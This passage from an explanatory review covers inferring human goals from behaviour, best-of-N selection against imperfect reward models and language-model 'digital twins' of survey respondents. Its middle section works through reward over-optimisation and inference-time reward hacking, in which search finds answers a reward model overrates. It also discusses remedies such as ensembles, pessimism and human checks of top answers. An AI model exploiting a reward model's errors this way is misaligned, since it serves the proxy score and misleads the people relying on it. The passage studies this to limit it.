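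A tiny error can matter a lot, as an example with money shows. Suppose a system assumes that a man values a reward next year at 0.90 of the same reward today. It considers whether his goal has a hidden part that gives him 90 units when he enters some situation and takes away 100 a year later. Under that assumption the two cancel, because 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0, so the system can't tell from his behaviour whether the hidden part exists or how large it is. But if his true factor is 0.91, the hidden part is worth −1, and a version a thousand times larger would be worth −1,000, which could outweigh everything else he wants.

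A sensible system would avoid goals with enormous hidden rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible goals might avoid some of their results, as long as the true goal is still allowed. This helps explain why Hong, Bhatia and Dragan found so little trouble. The goal in their experiments was a single number, so it could have no hidden parts. They also assumed that only one goal fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. The optimistic results are good evidence for narrow tasks with a few known possible goals. The pessimistic results show that success isn't guaranteed in broader tasks, but they don't show how often large errors would occur.

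Some biases make a person's goal hard to define. Someone might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On day 30, they will want the $100 instead. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that behaviour doesn't contain enough information to find the best policy for people who discount the future in this way. People who are still learning pose a similar problem, because their early choices partly reflect ignorance. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a system can infer such a person's goal under certain assumptions about how their choices improve, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

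### Searching for the highest score

A reward model can cause trouble even when its goal is clear and its errors are harmless on average. Suppose a system generates 1,000 answers to a question and picks the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. The answers' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the true value plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between scores and true values is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which would be a good result for many models of people.

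The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve is about 3.24 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2 rather than 1, so the top score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Half of the variation in scores comes from true value and half from error, so on average half of the top score is error, and the chosen answer is worth only about 2.3. A search for high scores finds answers that the model overrates as well as good ones.

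The chosen answer is still far better than a random one, which would be worth 0. With errors like these, a wider search keeps helping, though by less than the scores suggest. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains something that makes the model score it 10, and such answers are worth 0 on average. The correlation between scores and true values falls only from 0.71 to 0.69. The table gives averages for the chosen answer.

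| Answers searched | True value, ordinary errors only | True value, with rare large errors | Score, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

With the rare errors, searching 100 answers is useful, but searching 10,000 is no better than picking one at random, even though the score keeps rising as the search grows.

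In early work on language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar pattern, now called reward over-optimisation. They used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences and optimised answers against a weaker one. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this eventually made answers worse by the stronger model's standard, both when they picked the highest-scoring of several answers (best-of-N) and when they trained the language model to earn high scores.

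Later research has focused on when this happens and how to limit it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N has this problem when N is large. It also cites evidence that training on reward scores can still go wrong when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors, like the rare ones in the table, are more common than in a bell curve.

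One remedy is to average several reward models. In the example with ordinary errors, averaging four models with independent errors would raise the chosen answer's value from 2.3 to 2.9. But models trained on the same ratings tend to share mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that such ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it, and proposes pessimism, which lowers scores where the reward model may be unreliable. This works only if the system can identify the unreliable scores. Halving every score in the example would correct the chosen answer's score from 4.6 to 2.3, but the system would still choose the same answer.

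*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes testing a reward model before deployment by checking its accuracy on the answers it scores highest, since a search for high-scoring answers will select from those. The check requires a way to judge answers that doesn't depend on the model. A test on typical answers can easily miss the ones the model overrates. If it overrates one answer in 1,000, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including such an answer.

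Even a model that predicted ratings perfectly would reproduce the raters' mistakes. If people give high ratings to confident answers without checking them, a reward model will learn to do the same, and a search for answers it scores highly will find ones that sound confident and are wrong. More ratings of the same kind would make the model better at predicting this mistake. Correcting it requires an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, such as that a rating counts for more if the rater has checked the facts.

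### Simulated participants

Most people who use a language model to simulate participants start with an assistant such as ChatGPT, because it is easy to use. But Binz and colleagues found that training a text-predicting base model to be an assistant makes it worse at predicting people. They measured this effect on 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people.

The loss in fit, measured as Cohen's d (the average difference divided by its spread), was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are small but seem to be growing. In successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap between the base model and the instruction-following version rose from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

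Binz and colleagues found that assistants did worse than base models on both log-likelihood and the accuracy of their single best guess. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because giving too little probability to the less common answers would worsen log-likelihood without changing the best guess. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that training for correct answers overwrites what the base model had learned about human mistakes.

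Binz and colleagues found that giving the model details about the person, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, hardly improved its predictions, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02. The transcripts also contained the person's earlier responses, which may already have given the model much of the information these details could provide.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave language models far more information. They built "digital twins", which were simulations of particular people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then invited the real people back for 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. To score accuracy, they took the average gap between the two answers as a share of the response scale and subtracted it from 1.

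| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation between person and simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' 75% accuracy is only 12 points above the 63% that random answers achieve. Twins given a person's 500 answers were no more accurate, within statistical error, than twins given only demographic facts, though they were somewhat better at telling people apart. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins that both answer 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the people in the right order.

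The twins' average answers missed the human averages by about 0.35 standard deviations. By the measure used in the choice prediction competitions, that makes the twins' averages about as informative as asking eight people (1/0.35²). The twins' answers also varied too little on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which matters when only strong opinions lead to action. Suppose interest in a product follows a bell curve with an average of 4 on a seven-point scale and a standard deviation of 1.5, and people buy if their interest is above 6. About 9% of people would buy, but twins with the right average and half the spread would predict less than 1%.

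The twins' answers were also too rational. They reflected facts that people didn't know, and they failed to reproduce some well-known biases. The default effect, for example, is people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the language model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. Reproducing a famous effect is therefore poor evidence that a simulation will predict how people respond to a new policy or product.

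Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, an assistant released in April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none of their variations raised the correlation above 0.23. Centaur did worse than GPT as the base model. This is compatible with Binz and colleagues' finding that Centaur's training improved its predictions on new tasks, because they compared it with Llama, the model it was built from, which is older and weaker than GPT-4.1. Centaur also wasn't designed to read 500 survey answers, and it has trouble generating a whole sequence of choices itself.

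Since predicting a group and predicting its members are separate tasks, *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) recommends that researchers state the level at which they compared twins with people. A market researcher who needs a rough average might be satisfied with the equivalent of eight respondents, but a doctor who wants to know whether a particular patient would accept a risky operation should not rely on a correlation of 0.20.

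### When prediction is enough

A model that only predicts choices can be enough when nobody needs to know why people make them. A canteen forecasting tomorrow's soup orders doesn't need to separate people's tastes from their mistakes. Skalse and Abate similarly point out that when a system only has to imitate people, the goal it infers can be wrong as long as it helps the imitation. The forecast should also concern people, choices and conditions similar to those in the model's data, since accuracy on one set of gambles often didn't carry over to another.

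The system should also limit how extensively it searches for answers that the model scores highly. Using a reward model to choose the better of two ordinary answers is fairly safe, because neither is likely to be one of the rare answers that the model scores far too highly. Using the same model to search millions of answers, or to train another system for weeks, is much more likely to turn up one of them. The amount of search therefore matters as much as the model's average accuracy when deciding whether to trust it.

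Fresh human data can make a moderate search much safer. In the example with 1,000 answers and ordinary errors, suppose people carefully evaluate the 20 answers the model scores highest and learn their true values. The best of the 20 is worth about 3.1 on average, compared with 2.3 for the model's first choice and 3.24 for the best of all 1,000. Having people evaluate only the model's top 2% therefore works nearly as well as having them evaluate every answer.

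The check also catches the rare answers that the model badly overrates, as long as the search isn't too wide. Among 1,000 answers there is typically one, and people will reject it. Among 100,000 there are about 100, all with scores of 10. These fill the top 20 places, so the people checking never see a good answer that the model scored accurately. They would still discover that the model had failed, which they couldn't tell from its scores alone.
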